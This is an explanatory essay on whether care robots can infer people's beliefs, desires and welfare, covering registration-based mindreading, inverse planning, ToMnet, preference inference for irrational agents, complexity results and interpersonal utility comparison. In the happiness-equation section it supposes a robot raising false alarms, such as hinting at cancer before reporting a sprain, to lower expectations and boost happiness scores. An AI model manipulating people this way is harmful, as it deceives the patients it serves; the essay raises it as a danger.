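All these formats are demanding, and a robot that helps around the house may not need them. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, ask what a creature could represent that would let it keep track of other people's beliefs without having the concept of belief. Their answer uses two simpler relations. Someone *encounters* an object when it is close enough, well enough lit and not hidden from her. She *registers* it at the place where she most recently encountered it. Four principles connect these relations to action:

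1. People's movements have goals.
2. Someone can't act on an object she has never encountered.
3. She will succeed only if the object is where she registers it.
4. She will act as if the object is where she registers it, even if it isn't.

A robot could keep a table of where each person last saw each object. It would pass the Sally and Anne test, because the table would list the basket as the place where Sally last saw the toy, and the robot would predict that she will act as if the toy is still there.

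Butterfill and Apperly think this might explain how scrub-jays, chimpanzees and infants seem to allow for what others have seen. The evidence from infants is disputed. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) repeated a well-known experiment with 160 two-year-olds. Only about half looked towards the place where a person was about to act, so the experiment may not measure what children expect. For a robot, it matters more whether Butterfill and Apperly's approach works than whether infants use it.

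Registration works for a useful range of moral tasks. The robot can tell Sally that her toy has moved, or show a nurse where a colleague put the keys. It can see that Anne moved the toy while Sally was away. Butterfill and Apperly allow registration to be extended to cover what is in a container as well as where things are. With that extension, the robot can also excuse Grace if someone replaced the sugar with poison after she last looked.

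But if the container always held poison and the label was wrong, Grace never encountered any sugar in it. As far as the robot can tell, she encountered poison and served it. A registration can be wrong only if the world has changed since the person last looked, but people can also misunderstand what is in front of them.

Mistakes about identity cause similar trouble. Suppose a patient complains about Dr Shah to a visitor, without realising that the visitor is Dr Shah. Registration is a relation to the man himself, however she thinks of him, so if she registers the visitor in the chair, she registers Dr Shah in the chair. The robot would conclude that she insulted him to his face. *Do Humans Have Two Systems to Track Beliefs and Belief-like States?* (Apperly and Butterfill, 2009) describes absences as another limit. The robot couldn't represent a patient's belief that there are no painkillers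 left, which may be why she hasn't asked for any. One registration also can't be about another, so the robot couldn't represent Anne's plan to make Sally believe something, and would miss most lies and promises.

Adults may use both kinds of mindreading. *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults* (Low, Apperly and colleagues, 2016) describes experiments with a toy robot that is red on one side and blue on the other, and an onlooker who thinks it is two robots. Most adults correctly said where the onlooker would reach, but their eyes went to the wrong box. Low and colleagues conclude that a fast system tracks registrations while a slower one handles full beliefs. Other psychologists think people have a single system from infancy, which some tasks make harder to use. A care robot could copy the two-system design, using the table when someone loses their keys and something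 closer to a full logic of belief when it has to decide whether someone lied.

### A definition that covers all the formats

Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that researchers have built partial systems without first agreeing on what they were trying to build. Cuzzolin's definition has two parts. A learning process f takes an agent a in an environment e and produces a model m, and the model takes an environment and produces a set of *insights* o about the agent:

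f: (a, e) ↦ m

m: e ↦ o

An insight can be a prediction, an emotion, an intention or an explanation of something the agent did. It can be a single answer or a set of probabilities, so a possible-worlds table, an influence diagram and a list of registrations could all serve as m. In a second version, f assigns models to classes of agents and changes over time. A robot could then start with a general model of nurses and gradually build one for a particular nurse.

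Unlike the individual formats, the definition distinguishes between having a model of someone and being able to learn one. The system that solved the trolley problems had a model of its situation only because its designers wrote it. Cuzzolin also lists eight principles for f. It should keep learning from experience, use both observation and interaction, and start from the machine's own way of thinking when it has no information about the other agent. It should combine simulation with hypothesis testing, look for evidence when it is uncertain, handle beliefs about beliefs, produce many kinds of insight and represent its own uncertainty.

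The definition doesn't require the insights to be true, so whether a program qualifies depends mostly on the principles. A program that always reports "Sally is happy" gives an output for every environment, as m should, but it fails the principles because it never learns anything about Sally.

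## Can a machine work out what people believe and want from what they do?

A robot with a good format for storing Sally's beliefs and desires still has to be told what they are or work them out. Designers can supply them for a trolley problem that takes 40 statements to describe, but they can't for a care home, where what people know and want changes all day, so the robot has to work most of it out from what people do.

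### From actions to beliefs and desires

A planner starts with beliefs and desires and works out what to do. *Inverse planning* reverses the process. The observer assumes that a person acts roughly rationally, and asks which beliefs and desires would have made her action likely. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, combines the answer with what the observer thought beforehand:

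P(beliefs, desires | action) ∝ P(action | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two numbers on the right for each combination of beliefs and desires, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose Sally left a toy in the basket and a book in the box, and Anne has swapped them. Sally comes in and walks to the basket. Beforehand, the household robot put the chance that she would want the toy at 70%, the chance that she would want the book at 30%, and the chance that she had missed the swap at 80%. It assumes that 90% of the time people go to the place where they expect to find what they want, and that otherwise they go to the other place.

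| Sally wants | She thinks the toy is in | Probability beforehand | Chance she would go to the basket | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | Basket | 0.56 | 0.9 | 0.504 | 85% |
| Toy | Box | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.014 | 2% |
| Book | Basket | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.024 | 4% |
| Book | Box | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.054 | 9% |

Sally probably wants the toy and wrongly thinks it is in the basket, so the robot should tell her about the swap. But if the robot learns that Sally watched the swap through the window, it has to drop the first and third rows. The chance that she wants the book is then 0.054 / 0.068, or 79%. The robot therefore can't work out what she wants from her walk to the basket without considering what she believes.

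### The missing food truck

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested whether people reason like this. Participants watched an animated triangle that represented a hungry student. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes come to campus, which has only two parking spots for them. The student can see the Korean truck from the door. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, turns back and eats at the Korean one. People inferred that he most wanted Mexican food and had thought the Mexican truck was behind the building, though that truck never appears in the scene.

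The team's program makes the same inference. It assumes that the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs rationally, and usually chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where each step slightly reduces utility. The inference explains what he did better than any other, because he would have stopped at the first truck if he had wanted Korean food most, and stayed at the second if he had wanted Lebanese food most.

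The team compared the program's answers with the average ratings of 16 people across 73 such scenes. They also tested simpler programs. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

| Program | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Assumes the student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Ignores the effort of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 |
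| Uses only the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The program that used only movement did as well as the full inverse planning program on beliefs, but the researchers had fitted its ten weights to people's answers. It did worse in a second experiment, where its answers correlated with people's at 0.61, compared with 0.91 for full inverse planning. In this experiment, people couldn't see the food carts and had to infer where they were from a customer's path. They knew that he liked Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. In one scene, he looks at the north cart, walks on to the west one, and comes back to eat at the north one. Most people worked out that the Burmese cart was in the north and that the Afghan cart was in the west but closed. If a nurse opens a cupboard, looks inside and walks away, a hospital robot could use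 the same reasoning to infer that the cupboard has probably run out of what she needs.

These results are good but have two limits. They measure agreement with human observers, and can't show whether anyone inferred real desires correctly, because a triangle has none. The team also left out five of the 78 scenes made for the first experiment because the student's path didn't fit a rational agent, but a care robot would have to deal with residents who behave irrationally.

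### Learning to predict without a theory

Baker and colleagues wrote the assumption of rational action into their program. Dindo, Donnarumma and colleagues (2015), in *The intentional stance as structure learning*, propose that people acquire a model of rational action by starting with a simple scheme, in which beliefs and desires lead to intentions and intentions to actions, and refining it as they interact with others. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, tried to do without a built-in scheme. Their neural network, ToMnet, learned to predict the behaviour of simple artificial agents solely from observations of many of them.

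The agents moved around an 11-by-11 grid containing coloured objects. One part of ToMnet summarised an agent's past behaviour, another summarised what it had done so far in the current grid, and a third used both summaries to predict what it would do next. ToMnet could infer from past behaviour alone which object an agent preferred and whether the agent would go out of its way to get it. It also separated some of the agents into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that explored by following walls on the left and one that followed walls on the right.

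The researchers then built a version of the Sally and Anne test. An agent sees its favourite object but has to visit another square before returning for it. When it reaches that square, the objects sometimes swap places. The agents could see only two squares in each direction, so they changed course if the swap happened nearby and went back to the old location if it was further away. ToMnet could see the whole grid, yet it correctly predicted both reactions in agents it had never encountered, even when its training had included no swaps.

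So a machine can learn to allow for false beliefs without a programmer giving it a theory of belief. It is less clear that ToMnet represented beliefs, because a rule that distant changes don't affect an agent's next move would produce much the same predictions. To get explicit descriptions of an agent's beliefs from ToMnet, the researchers had to train the agents to report where they thought each object was, and then train ToMnet on those reports. The researchers acknowledge that people don't have this kind of access to each other's minds.

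ToMnet also needed a lot of data. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites a calculation by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger that it took 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby. To learn from that many samples in six months, a baby would need 175,000 labelled examples a day.

More data would improve a machine's predictions, but to help people it also needs to know what they value. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A machine could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what this person values.

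### Three explanations for a cup of tea

The smoker's case is an example of a general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides any explanation of behaviour into two parts. A *reward function* R gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a *planner* p turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases.

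Suppose a resident called Ruth takes tea every time someone offers her tea or coffee. At least three explanations fit.

| Ruth is | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How she chooses | What the robot should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes what she values more | Tea |
| Reversed | −1 | 0 | Takes what she values less | Coffee |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever its value | Either |

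Watching Ruth for longer doesn't help, because all three explanations predict tea every time. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains even if the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation. They prove that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, because a planner that produces π regardless of R meets this condition.

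Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits their data. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference can't distinguish what people want from the exact opposite. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A programmer can turn any explanation of Ruth's behaviour into its opposite just by reversing both the sign of her values and the way she uses them. This hardly lengthens the program, so the two explanations are almost equally simple.

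The true explanation may even be more complicated than the absurd ones, because it would have to include the size of every human bias and how that size varies. For example, people tend to offer more money for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the true explanation is more complicated, an observer who prefers simple explanations would favour the wrong ones. Armstrong and Mindermann give good reasons to expect this but leave it as a conjecture. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation was a single symbol.

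One could object that the reversed Ruth is impossible. According to functionalism, a state is a desire for coffee partly because it tends to make people get coffee. A state that always made Ruth avoid coffee would be an aversion. This objection seems right, and it would rule out people who always do the opposite of what they want. But it doesn't settle the smoker's case, in which the desire to quit affects only some of what the person does.

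Ordinary inconsistency causes the same difficulty. Suppose Ruth chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. No stable ranking fits all three choices. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) point out in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* that an observer who wants to find her "true" preferences has to decide which choice was the mistake, and the rules of rationality don't determine which it was.

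### Allowing for temptation

One way to decide is to use a theory of how people go wrong. Evans and colleagues gave their program a theory of two human weaknesses, false beliefs and impatience. They modeled impatience with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures the person's impatience.

With k set to 1 and delays in days, $100 now is worth 100, while $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55. If both rewards are 30 days further away, the $100 is worth 100/31, or about 3.2, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or about 3.4. The person plans to wait for the larger sum, but changes her mind when the thirtieth day arrives.

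Evans and colleagues imagine two people who both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, which goes past the shop, and ends up eating doughnuts. Beth expects to be tempted and takes a longer route. A program that assumes people are rational apart from random errors can explain Alice's path only as an error. A program that allows for impatience infers that she values the café more than the shop, though not by enough to resist when the doughnuts are close.

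In another example, someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program gives a 59% probability that this person prefers the café, while a program with no theory of impatience concludes that the person prefers doughnuts. That is only slightly better than even odds, which seems appropriate after three meals. When the researchers asked 120 people to explain paths like Alice's and Beth's, the people also rated explanations involving temptation highest. But they had already seen the same person go to the café twice, which made those explanations more plausible.

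This partly supports Bello and Bringsjord's view that machine ethics should start from how people actually think. To work out what Alice values, a machine needs a theory of temptation, although it doesn't have to be tempted itself. The theory also has to be accurate, because a robot that mistook ordinary liking for temptation would hide doughnuts from people who simply like them. Even if the robot identified someone's preference correctly, satisfying it might not make her life better.

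### Staying uncertain and asking

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines should try to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain about what those preferences are. One version of this idea is *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. As Mao and colleagues describe it, a person and a robot work on a task with the same reward function. The person acts on that function, and the robot has to learn it while they work.

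Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to ask. Suppose it is 60% sure that Ruth wants tea. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong drink 0, and bothering her with a question subtracts 0.1. Bringing tea is worth 0.6 on average, while asking first is worth 0.9, provided she answers correctly. Once the robot is more than 90% sure, it does better to bring the tea without asking. A robot that was certain from the start would never ask, and would have no reason to revise that belief if she objected.

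But uncertainty alone doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. If the robot initially assigns equal probability to the rational Ruth and the reversed Ruth, the probabilities will still be equal after a thousand cups of tea. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is also behaviour, and a reversed Ruth who wanted coffee would say "tea".

To learn anything from the answer, the robot has to assume that people usually say what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative assumptions*, because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They think people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about who is being irrational. Watching people could never justify the assumptions to someone who started without any, but designers already have some, so they can reasonably build a robot that assumes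 Ruth means "tea" when she says "tea".

People's statements about their own values change with the order of the questions, and Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Apperly and colleagues add that philosophers have long disputed whether people know their own thoughts accurately. When someone reports why she did something, she may be interpreting herself much as she would interpret another person. The smoker's statement that she wants to quit is therefore important evidence, but the robot can't assume that it describes her reward function accurately.

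Language can also supply the assumptions themselves. Novels, letters and advice columns often explain why people did things and which choices they regretted. A system that learned from them could pick up many shared assumptions that nobody has managed to write down as rules. It would also pick up the writers' mistakes, and would learn less about people whose lives few writers describe.

### What behaviour can reveal

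With suitable assumptions, behaviour can reveal some preferences precisely. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. Suppose a nurse calls the doctor whenever she thinks there is more than a 20% chance that a patient has an infection. At exactly 20%, the two possible mistakes must seem equally serious to her:

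0.2 × (badness of missing an infection) = 0.8 × (badness of a needless call)

A nurse who calls about a possible infection once its probability reaches 20% considers a missed infection four times as bad as a needless call. If every patient were obviously ill or obviously well, she would make the same decisions as a nurse with a 60% threshold, and nobody could tell their values apart. The paper therefore finds, surprisingly, that uncertain decisions make preferences easier to identify. Under certain conditions, the method finds exact preferences even when the person doesn't decide optimally.

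Another way to learn how people go wrong is to watch them in situations where we already know what they want. Drivers, for example, don't want to hit obstacles, so their collisions are evidence about their skill. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) warns that inferences about preferences can go badly wrong if the assumed model of behaviour is even slightly wrong. It proposes training a system on tasks with known rewards, so that the system learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. This is promising for common mistakes, but it relies on people making the same kinds of mistakes when we don't know what they want.

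People also change as they learn. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier methods that model human error assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed, so the paper considers someone who is still learning. A new resident who picks a different dessert every night may be finding out what she likes, and a robot that averaged her first week's choices would misjudge her tastes.

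Beliefs are hard to identify for similar reasons. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers what an observer can conclude about an AI system when several models of the world could explain its behaviour. The observer works out every action the system might take in new circumstances under any of the models that fit, without choosing one. A robot could reason about people the same way. If a patient reaches for a bottle of cleaning fluid, the robot can stop her without first deciding whether she thinks it is water or has misread the label.

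### The cost of keeping track

Even with the right assumptions, the calculation may take too long. In the food cart experiment, the program had to consider only 24 possible worlds. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best plan is intractable in general when an agent can't see everything, though approximate methods can handle some problems with millions of states. Their program has to solve that planning problem for every set of beliefs and desires it considers.

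Working out beliefs is no easier for logic-based systems. In *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, Iris van de Pol, Iris van Rooij and Jakub Szymanik (2016) proved that deciding whether a statement about someone's beliefs is true, given a starting situation and the events that followed, is *PSPACE-complete*. This means the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Known methods for such problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

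The growth comes from ambiguous events. Suppose Anne may or may not have moved the toy each time Sally left the room. Each absence can double the number of possibilities the robot must track. There could be 1,024 times as many as at the start after 10 absences, and over a billion times as many after 30. In general, the number of possibilities can grow by a factor of e^u, where u is the number of updates and e is the largest number of possible events at each update. Van de Pol and her colleagues proved that the problem is manageable if e and u are both small.

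Many psychologists had blamed the difficulty on nested beliefs, such as what Anne thinks that Sally thinks. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2018), by the same researchers, proves that the depth of nesting does not make the problem intractable. The problem can be hard even when it involves only simple beliefs about facts. A designer would therefore gain more by limiting how many ambiguous events a robot tracks than by stopping it from reasoning about nested beliefs.

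These results concern the hardest cases, and much of daily life may be easier. But even a robot that knew what everyone thinks would still have to work out what to do. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) examines which moral problems are tractable for minds and machines. If a robot has 30 possible tasks and no time to do them all, it can choose from over a billion combinations. A utilitarian robot that tried to compare the consequences of every combination would keep the residents waiting while it calculated.

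### Which thoughts to consider

Apperly and colleagues ask how people work out what others are thinking so quickly. Nearly every adult says that Sally will look for her toy in the basket. Yet Sally could know that Anne always moves it, or believe that it is in the basket every day except Thursday. Ruling out every such possibility would take an infinite number of observations.

One proposal is that people work out what someone is thinking in three steps. First, they use firm rules to exclude most possibilities, such as Anna Karenina having opinions about smartphones. Next, a few plausible thoughts come to mind, shaped by years of conversation with other people. Finally, they select the thought that best fits the context.

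One experiment shows how much context matters. Young adults looked at a picture of a man with his daughter and chose among four descriptions of his thoughts. Of those given no further information, 60% chose "focused on what she is saying" and 20% chose "worried about the news he is about to pass on". Of those who read that he had invited her out to tell her he was divorcing her mother, 20% chose the first and 80% the second. Each condition had only 20 people, but the difference is large.

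Apperly and colleagues conclude that good mindreading means reaching the interpretation that a group of people, including the person whose mind is being read, would agree on after enough discussion. This may be the best standard available to psychologists, but it is risky for a care robot. If the staff all agree that a silent patient is comfortable when she is in pain, the robot shouldn't aim to agree with them. Including the patient in the group helps only if she can take part in the discussion.

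Their evidence also suggests that a robot should be able to interpret people from many backgrounds. In a study of 2,612 adolescents and adults, participants understood stories about social situations better when they themselves resembled the person whose experience the story described, though the best mindreaders depended least on this resemblance.

Apperly and colleagues suggest that a neural network could generate plausible thoughts and a formal method could then choose among them. This would avoid searching through every possible mind, but the formal method could only choose from what the network generated. Suppose a robot offers a patient her pill and she pushes it away because she is fasting. If the robot considers only that she is refusing treatment, has forgotten that she needs the pill, or thinks it is poison, it will use Bayes' rule to divide all the probability among three wrong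 explanations. The robot's designers could reserve some probability for explanations it hasn't considered, which would give it a reason to ask her.

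## Can another being's welfare be represented and compared?

A robot that has worked out what a smoker wants still needs some idea of her welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her, before it can help her. If helping her makes someone else worse off, the robot has to compare her welfare with theirs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of welfare into three kinds. Hedonists count pleasure and pain, and desire theorists count whether people get what they want. Objective list theorists name several goods, such as friendship and knowledge, that benefit people for reasons other than pleasure or satisfied desire. A machine would need different information to assess welfare under each kind of theory.

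| Account | What the machine has to store | Where it could get the information |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | How good or bad each moment feels, and for how long | Reports, faces, behaviour |
| Satisfied desire | What the person wants, how strongly, and whether it has happened | Choices and statements, then facts about the world |
| List of goods | The list, a weight for each item, and how much of each the person has | Philosophers or the public for the list, observation for the rest |

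On the desire account, even a perfect model of someone's mind isn't enough to determine their welfare. If Ruth wants her daughter to be safe, her desire is satisfied only if her daughter really is safe, whatever Ruth believes.

### Where the accounts disagree

The choice of account often makes no difference, since relieving pain nearly always improves a life on all three. Philosophers test the accounts on cases where they conflict. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people whatever experiences they would most value, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing they are plugged in. Similarly, a care home might have a headset that convinces Ruth her daughter visits every day. The staff should leave it on if only pleasure counts, but if satisfied desires count, the headset doesn't give Ruth what she wanted, which was for her daughter to actually visit. Hedonists can reply that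 people get more pleasure from life when they care about things other than pleasure, which would explain why the headset seems wrong even if hedonism is true.

Desire theories have trouble with people who want what harms them. The encyclopedia describes a boy so angry with his mother for forbidding him to go to a nightclub that he wants to shoot himself. A theory that counts only present desires implies that he would be better off if he did. Counting desires over a whole life avoids this problem, but Derek Parfit's example of a free drug that gives no pleasure raises another. Anyone who takes the drug wakes every morning with a strong desire for more, and suffers without it. An addict satisfies 365 extra desires a year, so a machine that added up satisfied desires would recommend taking the drug.

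Desire theorists can give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as not being an addict. But people also adapt their desires to the lives they have. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, an orphan raised in a monastery can stay or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no idea what the other lives are like, though he might be better off outside. A resident whom nobody has taken outdoors for years may likewise stop wanting to go. A robot that measured her welfare by her desires would count keeping her indoors as good for her.

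The preference utilitarian's remedy is to count what people would want if they knew the facts. But if the resident doesn't want to go out now and would want to only if she were informed, a trip satisfies no desire she actually has. The encyclopedia argues that a theory on which the trip benefits her anyway is really an objective list theory. The remedy also doesn't resolve the case of a brilliant, fully informed mathematician who wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her.

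Objective lists handle the neglected resident well, but critics call them elitist because they may include things that a person neither enjoys nor wants. Some philosophers therefore count an item only if the person enjoys or wants it, which brings back the problem of adapted desires. But a robot could use a list without being bossy. It could judge that fresh air would do the resident good, offer her a trip, and accept her refusal.

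### An equation for happiness

The most developed attempt to compute a feeling comes from Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. In a brain scanner, 26 people chose 150 times between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, they moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. The team predicted the ratings with this equation:

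Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR_j + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV_j + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE_j

Each sum covers every choice j up to the latest one, t. If the person took the certain amount, CR is that amount. If she gambled, EV is the gamble's average payoff and RPE, the *reward prediction error*, is what she got minus that average. The baseline w₀ and the other three weights differ from person to person. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how fast the effect of earlier choices fades. It averaged 0.61, so a payoff five choices ago had about 8% of the effect of a new one (0.61⁵ ≈ 0.08).

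Suppose happiness changes by 4 points per pound of expected value (EV) and 6 points per pound of reward prediction error (RPE). Ruth gambles on winning £2 or nothing, an average of £1, and gets nothing. Her happiness changes by 4 × 1 + 6 × (−1) = −2. John gambles on losing £2 or nothing, an average of −£1, and also gets nothing. His happiness changes by 4 × (−1) + 6 × 1 = +2. The changes differ because John did better than he expected and Ruth did worse, even though both received the same amount.

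On average, the equation explained 47% of the variation in a person's ratings. It also fitted two more laboratory groups, of 22 and 21 people, and 18,420 people who played a smartphone version. When the team used the scanner group's weights to predict ratings in the other experiments, the equation typically explained a little over 23%. A robot that had just met a resident would face a similar problem because it wouldn't know her weights.

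Later tests have given mixed results. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), a replication with methods registered in advance, mostly confirmed the original findings. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, explained 64% to 69% of the variation in mood in three groups of volunteers and 47% in patients with mood disorders. But Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, compared equations of this kind with a straight line, which represents only a steady drift in mood over time. In a lottery task, their best equation beat the line in just 54% of people, and it had no term for expectations. Wang and colleagues had added a drift term to their equation, so some of its better fit may come from drift.

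It is also unclear which kind of surprise matters. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had 75 people bet on races between two cars. The players had to learn each car's chance of winning, while the prizes varied at random. Their happiness depended on how surprising a win or loss was, and the size of the prize made little difference.

The equation leaves out other people. Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, found that a partner's winnings also affected happiness, and that unequal outcomes lowered it even for the person who came out ahead. Grief, boredom and back pain appear only in the baseline w₀, if at all. The researchers also knew exactly what each gamble was worth. But to predict how disappointed Ruth will be by a short visit, a robot would first have to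 work out how long a visit she expected, so computing her feelings depends on modelling her beliefs.

Even an accurate equation for happiness would be dangerous to maximise, because a machine could make people happier by first lowering their expectations. Rutledge and colleagues calculate that passengers would on average be happier about a one-hour flight delay if the airline had first warned of a 50% chance of a six-hour delay. A hospital robot could do the same by suggesting that a patient might have cancer before reporting a sprain.

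### Adding up two people's welfare

Suppose Ruth wants music in the lounge and John wants quiet. A utilitarian robot would choose the option with the higher total welfare, so it needs a number for each person's welfare under each option. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get such numbers from one person's choices between gambles, provided the choices are consistent. For example, if John is indifferent between a third option and a gamble with equal chances of his best and worst options, the third option's number is halfway between the other two.

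These numbers have no fixed unit or zero point, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling all John's numbers, or subtracting 4 from each, doesn't change the choices they predict. In the table, Ruth's scores are always 4 for music and 1 for quiet.

| John's scores (music, quiet) | Total for music | Total for quiet | Worst-off person's score with music | Worst-off person's score with quiet |
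|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | **6** | 5 | **2** | 1 |
| Doubled: 4, 8 | 8 | **9** | **4** | 1 |
| Lowered by 4: −2, 0 | **2** | 1 | −2 | **0** |

Doubling John's scores reverses which option has the higher total, though nothing about John has changed. Subtracting 4 from them instead leaves the totals in the same order but reverses which option is better for the worst-off person. The economist John Harsanyi, a defender of utilitarianism, explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) that utilitarians have to compare gains and losses between people, while anyone who gives priority to the worst-off has to compare how well off people are. Leben's rule for robots gives priority to the worst-off, so it doesn't avoid the problem.

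The economist Lionel Robbins made the best-known case for scepticism in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), where he denied that comparisons between people's satisfactions are scientific. We can observe that John prefers quiet, but no observation shows that he gains more from quiet than Ruth does from music. Robbins later recalled a story about a Brahmin who said he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin but saw no way to prove him wrong. Mises Wire points out that Robbins did not call such comparisons meaningless, though people often think he did. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), a reprint of a comment from 1938, Robbins says the dispute has very slender practical implications. One can treat people as equally capable of happiness for moral reasons, without claiming to have measured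 that capacity.

Harsanyi thinks we can do better by imagining ourselves in another person's position with that person's psychology. He writes the welfare of person i in position A as

Uᵢ(A) = V(A, Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ lists everything about i's genes, upbringing and experience that affects what i gets out of life. Since Rᵢ covers all the differences between people, the function V is the same for everyone. To compare Ruth with John, we put each one's position and psychology into V. Harsanyi admits that we know V very imperfectly and make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures. He also admits that he might never be able to tell whether admirers of some obscure abstract art really enjoy it as much as they claim. But a judgement that can be mistaken is not meaningless.

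This is a good answer to anyone who says the question makes no sense, but it doesn't fully answer Robbins. A version of V that doubled the numbers for everyone with John's characteristics would predict the same choices. To reject that version, we have to assume that people who are alike in their brains and behaviour are alike in the strength of their feelings. This assumption seems reasonable for two residents of a care home, but less so for a resident and her cat.

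Other economists have looked for a common unit. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng uses the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. If Ruth notices ten steps between misery and contentment and John notices five, her range counts for twice as much as his. But she may only be better at telling her feelings apart, as a wine taster can distinguish more wines without enjoying them more.

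*Normalisation* uses a fixed rule to put everyone's scores on the same scale. The simplest version gives each person's best option 1 and worst option 0. If the only options are music, which Ruth prefers, and quiet, which John prefers, the two options tie, even if Ruth only mildly likes music and John has a migraine. The result also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the robot adds television, which Ruth scores 1 and John −6 on their original scales. John's scores become 0.8 for music, 1 for quiet and 0 for television, while Ruth's are 1, 0 and 0. Music now wins by 1.8 to 1, although nobody wanted television. Another version gives everyone's scores the same average and spread, but it too assumes that nobody has more at stake than anyone else. Normalisation can be a fair way to give people an equal say, but it then works as a voting rule rather than a measure of welfare.

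Happiness ratings don't provide the missing unit either, because two people who feel the same may put the slider in different places. Rutledge and colleagues fitted their weights to each person separately, and Blain and Rutledge normalised each person's ratings first. Both methods suit studying one person's moods, but they can't show which of two people is happier.

But a robot may not need an exact unit. On the original scores, music has the higher total as long as one of John's points is worth less than 1.5 of Ruth's. If the robot is confident of that, it can play music; otherwise, it could suggest taking turns. Harsanyi argues that philosophers have exaggerated the difficulty of comparing ordinary pleasures and calamities, and he seems right that people can compare a broken hip with a dull afternoon without a theory.

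### Whose welfare counts?

According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers think one account of welfare covers every being whose life can go well or badly, including animals and perhaps AI. Others propose different accounts for children and adults, or for humans and other animals. The choice affects what a machine would have to look for. A baby feels pain but has no desires about the shape of her life, so we can learn little about her welfare from a theory that gives priority to such desires.

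Welfare is even harder to represent when people lose the ability to explain themselves. Suppose a resident with dementia was a vegetarian all her adult life but now enjoys sausages and doesn't remember objecting to them. A hedonist robot would serve them, but a desire-based one would have to choose between what she wants now and what she wanted for fifty years, and it couldn't learn which to choose by observing her more closely.

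With animals, a machine first needs evidence of *sentience*, the capacity to feel. Researchers look for nervous systems similar to ours in the relevant ways, and for behaviour that goes beyond reflexes, such as guarding a wound or giving up food to avoid a shock. What a being says is good evidence in adult humans but poor evidence in software trained on human writing, which could produce complaints of pain whether or not it felt any. (Whether software could be conscious at all is a separate question.)

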